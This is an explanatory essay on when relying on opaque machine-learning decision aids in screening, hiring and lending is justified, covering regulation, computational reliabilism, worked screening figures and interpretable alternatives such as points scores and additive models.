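# When an opaque AI system is justified as a decision aid, and what relying on it does to human judgement

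## What an opaque decision aid is, and what human competence consists of

A decision aid is a system that advises a person, who then makes the decision. Radiologists use programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan, recruiters use programs that rank applicants, and loan officers check a credit score before they answer a customer. Printed checklists and formulas that nurses work out on paper are older examples. Many newer aids use machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to many past cases instead of following rules that somebody wrote down. These models are often opaque, which means that their users, and often their makers too, cannot follow how they get from a case to a particular output.

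Managers of clinics, hiring departments and benefits offices have to decide whether staff may rely on advice from an opaque AI system. That decision depends largely on whether the staff actually make the final decisions, why the system is opaque, and what a competent person is supposed to add.

### Advice and automated decisions

An automated decision is one that a system makes by itself, which on paper clearly distinguishes it from a decision aid. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draws a version of this distinction for medical software. Under its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), support software may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a health care decision, but its maker must not intend it to "replace or direct" the professional's judgement. The professional must also be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so the FDA excludes from this category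 software for critical, time-sensitive tasks, where a clinician is unlikely to have time for a review.

The FDA wrote this test only to decide which software is not regulated as a medical device. A program that analyses medical images remains a device however carefully the radiologist checks its output, so many decision aids fall outside the FDA's category. The FDA's test also depends on what the maker intends, whereas the test in British data protection law depends on what people actually do. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 classes a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

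The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, explains that phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should review the decision while it can still be changed, have the authority to change it, and have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. They should also weigh the data behind the output, and do all this for every decision, since spot checks leave some cases with no human involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late. If a manager reviews the record and then decides to issue a warning, a human has made the decision, even though the system prompted it.

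A decision aid can become an automated decision through the way people use it, without any change to the software. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan, and banks decide whether to lend. The Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless held, according to its press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), that the score is itself an automated decision in so far as banks give it "a determining role". A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

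Employers seem to make this mistake easily. The ICO gathered evidence on automated recruitment from more than 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), most thought their tools supported decisions, when in practice the tools were making them. The ICO itself, as quoted by Chambers, says a little more cautiously that many employers are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". The employers had volunteered to talk, so the finding gives no rate for employers in general, but it does suggest that a manager's honest description of a tool as "only advisory" is weak evidence that it is. How often staff depart from the advice is better evidence, although a low rate proves little by itself, because people would also rarely have reason to disagree with a very good aid.

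### Where opacity comes from

In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, the user's lack of training, and the scale of the computation.

The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. After a bank refused her a loan, the woman behind the SCHUFA case asked the agency how it had arrived at her score. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the agency answered that this was secret and gave her only general information about the data. The formula may have been simple, but she had no way to tell. Another source is lack of training. A hospital may publish a model's full code and statistics, and a specialist may find them easy to read, while the nurse who uses the model every day cannot understand them. Neither publication nor training removes the opacity that comes from scale, because the computation is so large and so unlike human reasoning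 that even the model's makers cannot explain why it produced a given output.

A product can be opaque in all of these ways at once, and each needs a different remedy. A regulator or a contract can end secrecy, at least towards an auditor. A course, or a colleague who knows statistics, can make up for missing training. None of these remedies does much about scale. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note in *Justifiability and AI* that people use the term "black box" both for models that are too big to understand and for models that a developer merely claims as a trade secret. A buyer who hears the term should ask which the seller means.

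*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard philosophical definition of opacity, developed with scientific simulations in mind. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if it has some epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it bears on whether X is justified in accepting the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all of those elements.

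On this definition, a process is always opaque to someone in particular. SCHUFA's formula was opaque to the applicant but may have been clear to the agency's statisticians. Opacity that comes from secrecy or lack of training can end when the person learns more. Scale can make a process essentially opaque to humans, because no one lives long enough or thinks fast enough to take in all of it.

### Why seeing every calculation does not yield a reason

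A neural network, the kind of model behind most image-reading aids, consists of many small units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum on if it is positive:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, and training on past cases fixes the weights w and the constant b. Suppose a small network performs 10 million multiplications on one scan and ends with the number 0.83, which the screen displays as "refer". An engineer can print every step. A clerk who checked one multiplication a second, day and night, would finish in about 116 days. The clerk would then know that the multiplications were correct, but not whether the network had responded to the shape of a shadow or to a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images.

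*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives two reasons why an AI system can be opaque. It performs too many operations for anyone to survey, and those operations are "sub-symbolic", meaning that no single calculation stands for anything a person would recognise, such as a tumour's edge. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar difficulty. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, but its owner would have no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. One practical consequence of opacity is that errors are hard to foresee. Buijsman's example is the Tesla driving software that mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Developers generally find such errors by testing, after the system has already made them.

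The example of the clerk also shows a weakness in Humphreys's definition. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, asks what the "relevant elements" are. If an element is a whole stage of the computation, there are only a few, and an engineer may well know the output of each, so the process is not opaque. If an element is a single multiplication, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek tried to repair the definition by calling a computation opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart finds this too narrow, and the network example supports him, because a clerk with unlimited time could complete the check and still lack a reason.

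Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits decision aids better because it concerns why an output arises, which is what a doctor or an applicant wants to know, and because it allows for degrees. Humphreys's habit of asking to whom a system is opaque, and when, is still worth keeping.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

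An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. A points score is the plainest example. An invented one for a screening clinic fits on a line:

points = 3 (abnormal blood marker) + 2 (age over 60) + 2 (smoker) + 1 (affected parent); refer at 5 or more

A 67-year-old non-smoker with an abnormal marker and healthy parents gets 3 + 2 = 5 points, and the clinic refers them. Without the marker they would have had 2 points and not been referred. A nurse can check the sum in a few seconds and can object to the result, for instance because a recent infection had raised the marker. Babic and colleagues describe the approach as replacing a complex model with a very simple one, and add that this is hard when the data are images or free text.

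A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque system's output that a separate method, or the system itself, produces afterwards. On the screen it may look just like the points score, for example "marker +0.31, age +0.12". But the points in the score are the calculation, so changing one changes the result, whereas the numbers in the post hoc display come from a second, simpler model fitted around this one case. The aid reached its output in a different way. Babic and colleagues give the example of two loan applicants, Steve and Stacey. The same method, applied to the same lending model, would give them accounts with different weights.

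### The four parts of decision competence

A person who works with a decision aid is meant to contribute decision competence, which has four parts: judging a case unaided, noticing when advice is wrong, giving reasons, and learning from results. The term "human judgement" is too vague to distinguish these parts. People can have one and lack another, so it helps to assess them separately.

**Judging unaided.** Unaided performance is how well a person does the task without the aid. It matters when the system is down and when a patient's case is unlike anything in the model's training data. It also supports the other parts of competence, since someone with no view of their own about a case has little to weigh the advice against.

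A person can **notice wrong advice** even from an aid that is better than they are overall. A radiologist who makes more errors than the program may still know that the patient moved during the scan. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is avoiding both. The skill of noticing wrong advice can fail without any sign of trouble. Buijsman describes an experiment by Nicolas Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it just as much after its answers got worse.

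**Giving reasons.** Babic and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action that helps here. A motivating reason is whatever moved a person to act, good or bad. A normative reason is one that justifies the act. "The program flagged it" may be a perfectly honest motivating reason for a referral. "The marker is high and there is no infection to account for it" is a normative reason, one that a patient or a colleague can examine. Courts already work with this difference: an appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not try to find out what truly went on in the trial judge's mind. Buijsman adds that people sometimes accept every fact in a decision and dispute only the reasoning, which they cannot do if nobody tells them what the reasoning was. (Computational reliabilism, the view that a belief based on a computer system is justified if the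 system is shown to be reliable, would let "the program is nearly always right" count as a good reason too.)

Doctors can learn from results only if the results come back, and in screening they come back unevenly. A person the clinic refers gets a further test, so a false alarm shows up within weeks. A person it sends home may return years later with advanced disease, or go to another hospital. When news of an error does arrive, a doctor who judged the case alone can work back to the step that failed, such as a marker they dismissed too quickly. A doctor who followed an opaque aid learns that the aid was wrong about this patient and may learn nothing further. Sometimes a pattern in the errors is enough to learn from. Buijsman grants that the moon's colour and shape explain well enough why a system mistook it for a traffic light, but many errors are subtler.

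Competence is also distinct from permission to use it. The ICO's list includes authority as well as training. A skilled reviewer will not contribute much with forty seconds per case and a manager who discourages overrides.

### Sensitivity, false alarms and the screening service

Comparing a person with an aid requires two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people *with* the condition whom a method flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of people *without* it whom the method flags. Either number can mislead on its own, because a clinic that refers everybody has a sensitivity of 100%, and one that refers nobody has no false alarms. Overall accuracy can also mislead. If 5% of people have a condition, a program that never flags anyone is right 95% of the time.

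Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate usually rise and fall together. For example, lowering the points score's referral threshold from 5 to 4 would refer more sick people, but also more healthy ones. To compare methods fairly, we therefore set their thresholds so that their false-alarm rates are equal, then compare their sensitivity.

In this invented example, a screening service handles 10,000 cases a year, of which 500 have the condition. It can leave the work to its professionals, use a transparent score of the kind above, or buy an opaque aid. Each option has a false-alarm rate of 10%.

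| Method, working alone | Sensitivity | Found, of 500 | Missed | False alarms, of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 80% | 400 | 100 | 950 |
| Transparent score | 86% | 430 | 70 | 950 |
| Opaque aid | 90% | 450 | 50 | 950 |

The opaque aid finds 50 more people with the condition each year than the professional does, and 20 more than the score does. Whichever of the three is used, only about three in ten of the people flagged have the condition, so someone has to deal with many false alarms.

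The table describes each method by itself, but a decision aid is always used by someone. The results the service would get from a professional using the opaque aid depend on which people each of them misses and whose view prevails when they disagree. If the professional always sided with whichever was right, together they would find at least 450 of the 500, and all 500 if they never missed the same person. A professional who always sided with whichever was wrong would find between 350 and 400, which is no better than working alone and perhaps much worse. Real professionals fall somewhere between these extremes, and the table doesn't show where.

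The head of this service must answer two questions. The first is whether the aid may be used at all, given that nobody can inspect its reasons. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, ask much the same about language models, namely when a decision-maker is justified in acting on a recommendation. The second is how using the aid will affect the people who use it. Vardi and Sedoc cite research from the early 1990s which found that decision aids change how much mental effort people spend, and with it how they search for and use information. Over the years, an experienced professional may lose a skill (deskilling), and a beginner may never acquire it because the aid did the work through which people learn it (never-skilling). The 80% in the table was measured on professionals who learned the job without the aid.

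## Whether reliability can justify relying on an aid nobody can inspect

Suppose the head of the screening service accepts the figures in the table. The opaque aid finds 450 of the 500 people with the condition and a professional finds 400, but nobody can say why the aid flags one person and clears another. Several philosophers think that using the aid can still be justified if it is reliable enough.

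### The case for yes

Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is justified in believing an output if they have good reason to think that the process behind it is reliable, even if they cannot follow the process.
2. Tests on cases with known answers can give them good reason to think an opaque aid reliable.
3. So a professional can be justified in believing the output of an opaque aid.
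4. Professionals owe it to the people they serve to prevent avoidable harm, and a less reliable method prevents less of it.
5. So when an opaque aid is more reliable than the alternatives, professionals may rely on it, and perhaps they should.

The point about harm is central to London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors have often used effective treatments before anyone could explain why they worked, so London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. In a passage Buijsman quotes, London argues that putting explainability ahead of accuracy is unwarranted in fields where we know little about the underlying causes, because some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed and other patients will have needless tests. In the screening service, 50 people a year would go undiagnosed.

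Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) considers three reasons for demanding an explanation. The first is the need for justification, which Krishnan, by Buijsman's account, answers in the reliabilist way, as in steps 1 to 3. The second is the worry about hidden discrimination, and the answer is that people can find bias by looking at who gets which outcome, without reading the model. This is a good answer where the outcomes are known for everyone. But a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its records cannot fully show whether it refused one group wrongly. The third is the problem of how a person should combine their own judgement with the system's output. The proposed solution is to know which features the system considered. Buijsman doubts this, because people in experiments did little better when researchers showed them such features.

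### Computational reliabilism

The fullest defence of steps 1 to 3 is computational reliabilism. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likelier that the next cup will be good too, which isn't true of a lucky cup from a bad machine. They apply this to computer simulations, arguing that if a person believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it, the belief is justified even if the person has never seen inside the simulation.

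On Goldman's version, a process only has to be reliable, and nobody needs a reason to think it is. This does not help a manager who must decide before the results are known. Durán and Formanek therefore add that anyone who considers a simulation reliable because it passed some check must be able to give reasons for trusting that check. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

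They list four sources of reliability. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, carry them over to medical AI under the name "reliability indicators":

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program computes what its designers intended, and validation compares its outputs with the world. The screening service could run the aid on past patients whose condition later became known.
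- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see which results they share. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, but one had 5–10% more of the population affected. That supports the timing more than the size.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Engineers keep methods that have worked and drop those that have not. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives the example of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
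- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this weak by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Jongsma's own example is dose-AI, an invented system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in trusting a dose because dose-AI is reliable, and the indicators are their grounds for calling it reliable.

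High accuracy on a test does not make a system reliable in this sense. Durán discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. They used about 1,850 photos, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 is no better than chance. When Wu and Zhang reassigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photos. Durán still calls the system unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects those with facial features such as the distance between the eyes.

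Durán is surely right to reject this system. Rejecting it requires knowing what goes into the network and what its labels mean, but not how it works inside, so the example does not turn reliabilism into a demand for transparency. It does show a disagreement with London, who defends accurate systems in areas where medicine has no causal theory. In those areas, we can learn little from whether a system fits existing knowledge. Suppose the screening aid responds to a pattern that no radiologist has described. London would judge the aid by its performance, while Durán would want more than that. A buyer whose only evidence is an accuracy figure has not yet shown that the system is reliable in Durán's sense.

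Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on transparency instead. If a second program displays how the first one works, the user needs a reason to believe the display, and the second program may be just as opaque. This is a problem for post hoc explanations but not for a points score, which a nurse can follow without a second program. Durán and Jongsma are also slightly inconsistent about transparency, as Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. Computational reliabilism is supposed not to require transparency, yet at one point Durán and Jongsma call transparency necessary for establishing reliability.

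### Is an opaque aid like a medicine?

People have taken paracetamol for decades, though researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues use this to argue that trust does not require understanding. In their view, we trust medicines because of the institutions around them: clinical trials, regulators, hospitals and our own doctors. If the public thought the FDA had no interest in patients' safety, its approval would give people little reason to trust a medicine.

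Véliz and colleagues see two differences between aspirin and algorithms. Many algorithms, unlike aspirin, change how they work as they take in new data. And people decide how an algorithm works, whereas how aspirin works is a fact of nature.

Even a model that never changes can become unreliable if the cases it is used on change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system trained while a toxic factory was operating in one postal district. When a scan is unclear and the patient lives there, the system rightly leans towards diagnosing a serious cancer. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the system still leans the same way, and some patients have surgery they don't need. Medicines can also lose their effect, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, but biologists understand resistance and know what to look out for. Nobody has a list of the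 facts an opaque aid's accuracy depends on, so nobody can say in advance which changes will matter.

Moving a system to another place raises the same problem. Durán suggests that some systems are only locally reliable, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Watson had succeeded in the United States, but hospitals in South Korea and Denmark found that only a fraction of its outputs matched their own doctors' best judgement. The disagreement does not show whether the system or the doctors were wrong, but it does suggest that a hospital should be wary of treating another hospital's results as evidence about its own patients.

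Drug trials also measure something different from most tests of a model. In a typical randomised drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, then count how many in each group do well. A test on past cases checks whether the model's outputs match the recorded diagnoses. A model could match nearly all of them and still do harm if many of the tumours it finds would never have troubled the patient. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment, because a patient who has had a tumour removed never learns whether it was dangerous. The comparison with medicines is therefore a good argument for an opaque aid that has passed something like a drug trial and is still monitored, but a much weaker one for an aid that has only scored well on past cases.

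### Is it like a human expert?

In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) proposes the relation between layperson and expert as a model for using opaque AI. Ross notes that we often act on reasoning we cannot follow. People leave their homes because a meteorologist forecasts a hurricane, and a patient would need something like a doctor's training to follow the doctor's reasoning completely. We think it responsible to defer in such cases, even when the stakes are high.

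But a doctor's reasoning is opaque only to laypeople. Another doctor can examine it, which is what makes second opinions and professional discipline possible. When a system is opaque because of its scale, even experts cannot examine its reasoning. You can also ask an expert further questions, and a good one will tell you if they have never seen a case like yours. Some models can attach a similar warning to an output, but somebody has to test whether those warnings are reliable.

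Someone who hears a hurricane forecast also usually has no forecast of their own, whereas a radiologist who reads a scan with an aid has an opinion that the aid sometimes contradicts. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, quote a remark that if the system cannot explain itself, such a disagreement is "merely decided in favour of one side" and never resolved. Ross's comparison therefore suits a beginner using an aid better than it suits a professional, although most of these aids are meant for professionals.

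Defenders of opaque aids reply that human experts are not very transparent either. Ross reports that Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that much proposed regulation would hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than people normally meet, and higher than necessary. Durán and Jongsma add that Zerilli and colleagues also reject the assumption that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. Babic and colleagues agree that human minds are opaque, since a judge's written opinion may leave out the real reasons for a decision, which the judge may not know either. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) accept that there may be a double standard but think the higher standard for AI is appropriate.

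Zerilli and colleagues are right that a stated reason is weak evidence of how a person actually reached a decision, but there are still grounds for demanding more evidence from an opaque aid than from a new colleague. One doctor's blind spot affects that doctor's patients, while a model running in a hundred clinics makes the same mistake in all of them. We also know from long experience that people get tired, hurry and have prejudices, and we have built safeguards against these failings. Software can fail in ways few people would have thought to guard against, such as mistaking the moon for a traffic light. It is less clear that these differences justify demanding transparency, since a larger and more varied test might find the same errors.

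### Believing an output and acting on it

So far the argument has mostly concerned epistemic justification, which is about whether a professional may believe the output. Whether they may act on it towards someone is a question of moral justification, and Durán and Jongsma say that justified belief is necessary for this but not sufficient. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety. Others would wait for the first symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and many of the babies would never develop the infection. Both groups may believe the algorithm, and its reliability does not settle which of them is right.

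A flag from the screening service's aid can justify action without justifying the belief that the person has the condition. Only 450 of the 1,400 people the aid flags each year have it, so a professional who concludes from a flag that the person has the condition will be wrong about two times in three. The professional is justified in believing only that the person has roughly a one-in-three chance of having it. That chance is easily enough to justify a cheap, safe second test, but nowhere near enough to justify surgery.

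The aid clears the other 8,600 people, and 8,550 of them, or 99.4%, are healthy. That figure should be compared with the 95% that a program would get right by clearing everybody. Durán and Jongsma describe a reliable system's results as "trustworthy most of the time", but being right most of the time cannot be the whole standard. The service has to know how often each kind of output is right and what the consequences of each kind of mistake are.

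In medicine, too, belief and action can be hard to separate. Véliz and colleagues imagine an opaque system that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on assumptions about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and neither the patient nor the doctor can find out whether the patient would share them. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is a lack of choice. They say the system should offer several treatments and the doctor should discuss their risks. This would help a great deal, but if the system ranks the treatments, the patient may still not know why one is ranked first.

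### What is needed besides reliability

Several recent papers treat reliability as what matters most and examine what else a justified use requires. In *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, Prince and Savulescu (2025) consider explainability, accuracy, the seriousness of the consequences, bias, the context and the degree of human involvement. They conclude that only accuracy and reliability are necessary, but that these will probably not be sufficient without further reasons specific to the decision. In a 2026 summary for a journal's blog, they mention urgency, patients' consent and regulatory oversight, and argue against automatic bans. This seems sensible, but it leaves the person in charge to weigh the reasons, so an emergency department and a routine screening service could both follow the advice and reach opposite decisions about the same aid.

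Babic, Savulescu and colleagues say the further reasons should justify how the use of a system distributes benefits and harms. In their main example, an algorithm ranks patients waiting for a kidney, and a patient called Tom asks why he is so far down. A post hoc explanation would not give him a motivating reason, because it does not describe what produced his rank. It would not give him a normative reason either, because a method that approximates a model does not track what is fair. A proper answer would refer to how badly Tom needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he would live with it, and would show that his race played no part.

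Babic and colleagues then describe a queue that would be hard to defend. Fifty white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, fill the first fifty places. Fifty Black patients in their twenties, all in good health, fill the rest, including Tom at number 57. If a coin toss had produced this order, someone might call the procedure neutral. Babic and colleagues think chance might be acceptable for handing out scarce vaccines in an emergency, but not for allocating organs in ordinary times.

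This approach suits the kidney queue because ranking patients is largely a question of policy, and people can debate a policy without inspecting the model. It suits screening less well because whether someone has the condition is a matter of fact, so what justifies referring them has to be evidence. Either the professional has some of their own, such as a high marker, or they rely on the fact that the aid is usually right. For a diagnosis, then, "justifiable" comes close to meaning "reliable, and used for a purpose for which its error rates are acceptable".

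One of Babic and colleagues' arguments also has a problem, because its example shows why transparency is useful. To show that understanding does not guarantee trust, they imagine a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. People who understood the system would rightly trust it less, but they could discover this rule only because the system was transparent. An opaque system could apply the same rule unnoticed for years, and an audit of outcomes would catch it only if somebody thought to record patients' cars.

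Buijsman argues that information about a system's goals, performance and biases lets people object to the system as a whole, but that a person cannot use it to tell whether the system went wrong in their own case. Tom's queue is so lopsided that the pattern shows the injustice. If a clerical error had put him at number 57 in an otherwise fair queue, the pattern would not show the error.

### The accuracy of the aid and the accuracy of the decision

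Buijsman's main objection is that a more reliable aid does not necessarily lead to less harm, because the outcome depends on what the professional does with the advice. Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter, and this objection does not concern the theory of justified belief.

A small calculation shows how much can get lost. Suppose that when the professional and the aid disagree, the professional keeps their own view in a share *k* of cases, regardless of who is right. Cases where they agree come out the same either way, so the result is a mixture of two rows of the table:

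people found = 450 × (1 − k) + 400 × k = 450 − 50k

The service finds 450 people if professionals always defer to the aid and 400 if they never do. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. At that rate the service would find 414 people, so the aid would add 14 rather than 50. False alarms would stay at 950, because both methods produce the same number. To find more than 450 people, professionals have to be good at judging when to keep their own answer and when to accept the aid's.

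Buijsman adds that decisions need correcting over time. Someone who disputes a decision, or a manager who wants to avoid repeating a mistake, has to know what went wrong, and an opaque aid makes that harder to discover. So a system that is more accurate at first could still lead to worse decisions over several years. People may also be owed reasons for decisions that affect them, regardless of the outcome.

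Buijsman concedes that if an opaque aid leads to better final decisions despite these problems, no objection based on outcomes remains. Buijsman also concedes that the explanations current methods provide mostly fail to improve people's decisions, so adding one to the screen is not an obvious remedy. The objection still shows that step 5 of the argument needs a different comparison, between the service's professionals with the aid and its professionals without it.

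### Transparency as something to argue with

Lim and colleagues (Savulescu again among them) think the debate has focused too much on what patients are owed and neglected what transparency does for doctors. They imagine a doctor who favours treatment X and consults a transparent model, which recommends Y. The doctor sees that the patient's ethnicity contributed to the recommendation, looks into it, learns of an associated genetic risk and changes the plan. If the model had been opaque and the doctor had simply deferred to it, this patient would have received the same treatment, but the doctor would have learned nothing to use with the next patient. Lim and colleagues use the term "critical engagement" for assessing the reasons for a model's recommendation and revising one's own judgement in light of them.

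With an opaque model, they argue, the same doctor must either stick with X, which is probably the worse treatment, or switch to Y against their own judgement, which nobody has shown to be mistaken. They regard switching as a loss of integrity. This seems the weaker part of the case, because a conscientious doctor might well care more about the patient's chances than about acting on their own convictions. The argument about learning is better and bears directly on decision competence.

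An explanation helps, however, only if it is true to the model and makes sense to the doctor. Lim and colleagues discuss a case in which a system recommends palliative care and its explanation gives heavy weight to the patient's liking for badminton. It is hard to see how a doctor could use that. They also accept that the most capable models may have no explanation that is both accurate and simple enough to understand.

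Having a language model write a plausible medical justification for each output would do little to solve this problem. Lim and colleagues compare such a system to a doctor who hires a brilliant rhetorician to defend every decision. The rhetorician could defend bad decisions just as well as good ones, so a good defence would give the patient very little evidence that the decision was right. The comparison is also a reason for caution about human justifications written after the event, which Babic and colleagues favour, because doctors can rationalise too.

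Lim and colleagues give hospitals a reason to choose transparent models, though greater accuracy may outweigh it. They do not claim that transparency is required, or even always preferable.

### When the user can check the output

All of this matters less when the user can check the output. In 2026, for example, AI systems found new mathematical proofs that mathematicians could verify in Lean, a formal language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

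The proof assistant Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic, and it rejects the proof if any step fails. It therefore doesn't matter that nobody can follow how an AI found the proof. The AI doesn't even have to be reliable. A system that produced 999 faulty proofs for every sound one would still be useful to mathematicians, because Lean would reject the faulty ones. So reliability is necessary only when users can't easily check the outputs.

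Mathematicians still have to read the formal statement to make sure it matches what they wanted to prove. They also have to trust the checker, since many formal proofs are too long to go through by hand. Trusting the checker is another case of computational reliabilism, but the checker's core is small enough for experts to inspect.

Outputs in everyday work are rarely as easy to check as a proof, but some come close. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a security system that wrongly flags a person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees that the person has no weapon, and corrects the error without needing to know why the system made it. In the screening service, a further test soon shows whether a flag was right. Nobody tests the 8,600 people whom the aid clears, so for them the service depends almost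 entirely on the evidence that the aid is reliable. Buijsman's own proposals for using opaque AI take advantage of the difference between checked and unchecked outputs, for example by having a system suggest tests that doctors then interpret themselves.

A prognosis is much harder to check. Babic and colleagues mention a system developed at Stanford that uses health records to predict whether a patient will die within the next three to twelve months, so that doctors can offer palliative care in time. When the prediction is made, the doctor has nothing to compare it with. A year later the doctor knows whether the patient died, but if the system had put the risk at 70%, neither outcome would show that it was wrong, and only the results of many similar patients could. The prediction may also have affected the outcome, since a patient who gives up chemotherapy because of it may live for a shorter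 or longer time than they otherwise would have. With a five-year prognosis, treatments may have changed and the developer may have replaced the model before the results come in. A doctor deciding today can rely only on how the system did with earlier patients and on any reason to think this patient resembles them.

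## Comparing the opaque aid with a transparent one

In the screening service, the transparent score finds 430 people a year and the opaque aid finds 450, so using the transparent score seems to mean missing 20 more people. But this is only one transparent score, and a better one might be possible. To find out, the service should build the best interpretable model it can, test it and the aid on the same cases, and then judge how much any remaining difference matters.

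*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) recommends that analysts start with black boxes, then try to match their performance with modern interpretable methods. The company selling the aid is unlikely to do this work well, because it has a reason to choose a weak interpretable model for the comparison. It also can't easily make money from a formula that anyone could copy. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) therefore suggests that the law should make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. A buyer can ask for the same report in a contract.

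### Points scores, trees and additive models

Doctors have written **points scores** by hand for decades, but it is hard to do well. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months adding and removing variables and rounding the numbers. A program called RiskSLIM does this by searching for the whole-number points, between −10 and 10, that minimise

prediction error on past cases + λ × number of items in the score

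The analyst chooses λ, which sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for a shorter score. One resulting score predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Its five items include one point for being 18 to 24 at release and minus one for being 40 or over. A total of −1 corresponds to a predicted risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 corresponds to 95.3%.

A **decision tree** is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Older programs, such as CART from 1984, choose the best question at each step and never revise the earlier ones. Newer programs search for the best whole tree, again with a penalty for size. On a set of loan data, Rudin and colleagues found a tree with only seven end points that was right about 72% of the time, about as accurate as the best black boxes. The search took 8.1 seconds. A rule list is a similar model,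 written as a chain of "if … else if …" statements.

A **generalised additive model** adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood marker) + f₃(years of smoking) + …

Each f is a curve that the program fits to past cases. In an ordinary linear model, every extra year of age adds the same amount to the score, whereas a curve can fall steeply and then level off. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says the risk of reoffending follows roughly this pattern with age. The best-known model of this type is Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves from many small corrections and can add terms for pairs of features. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the contributions an EBM displays for a case are exact, because the model's output is their sum.

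Some of these models are more transparent than others. A nurse can work out a four-item score in her head. With an EBM that has 37 features and some pairs of features, she can see that a patient's age raised the total and can look at the age curve, but she needs a computer to get the total. This difference matters for the debate about accuracy. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, say there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but accept that making a model extremely small almost always reduces accuracy somewhat. Both claims can be true because the researchers count models much larger than a four-item score as interpretable. The service should decide how much its staff need to be able to follow before it chooses a type of model.

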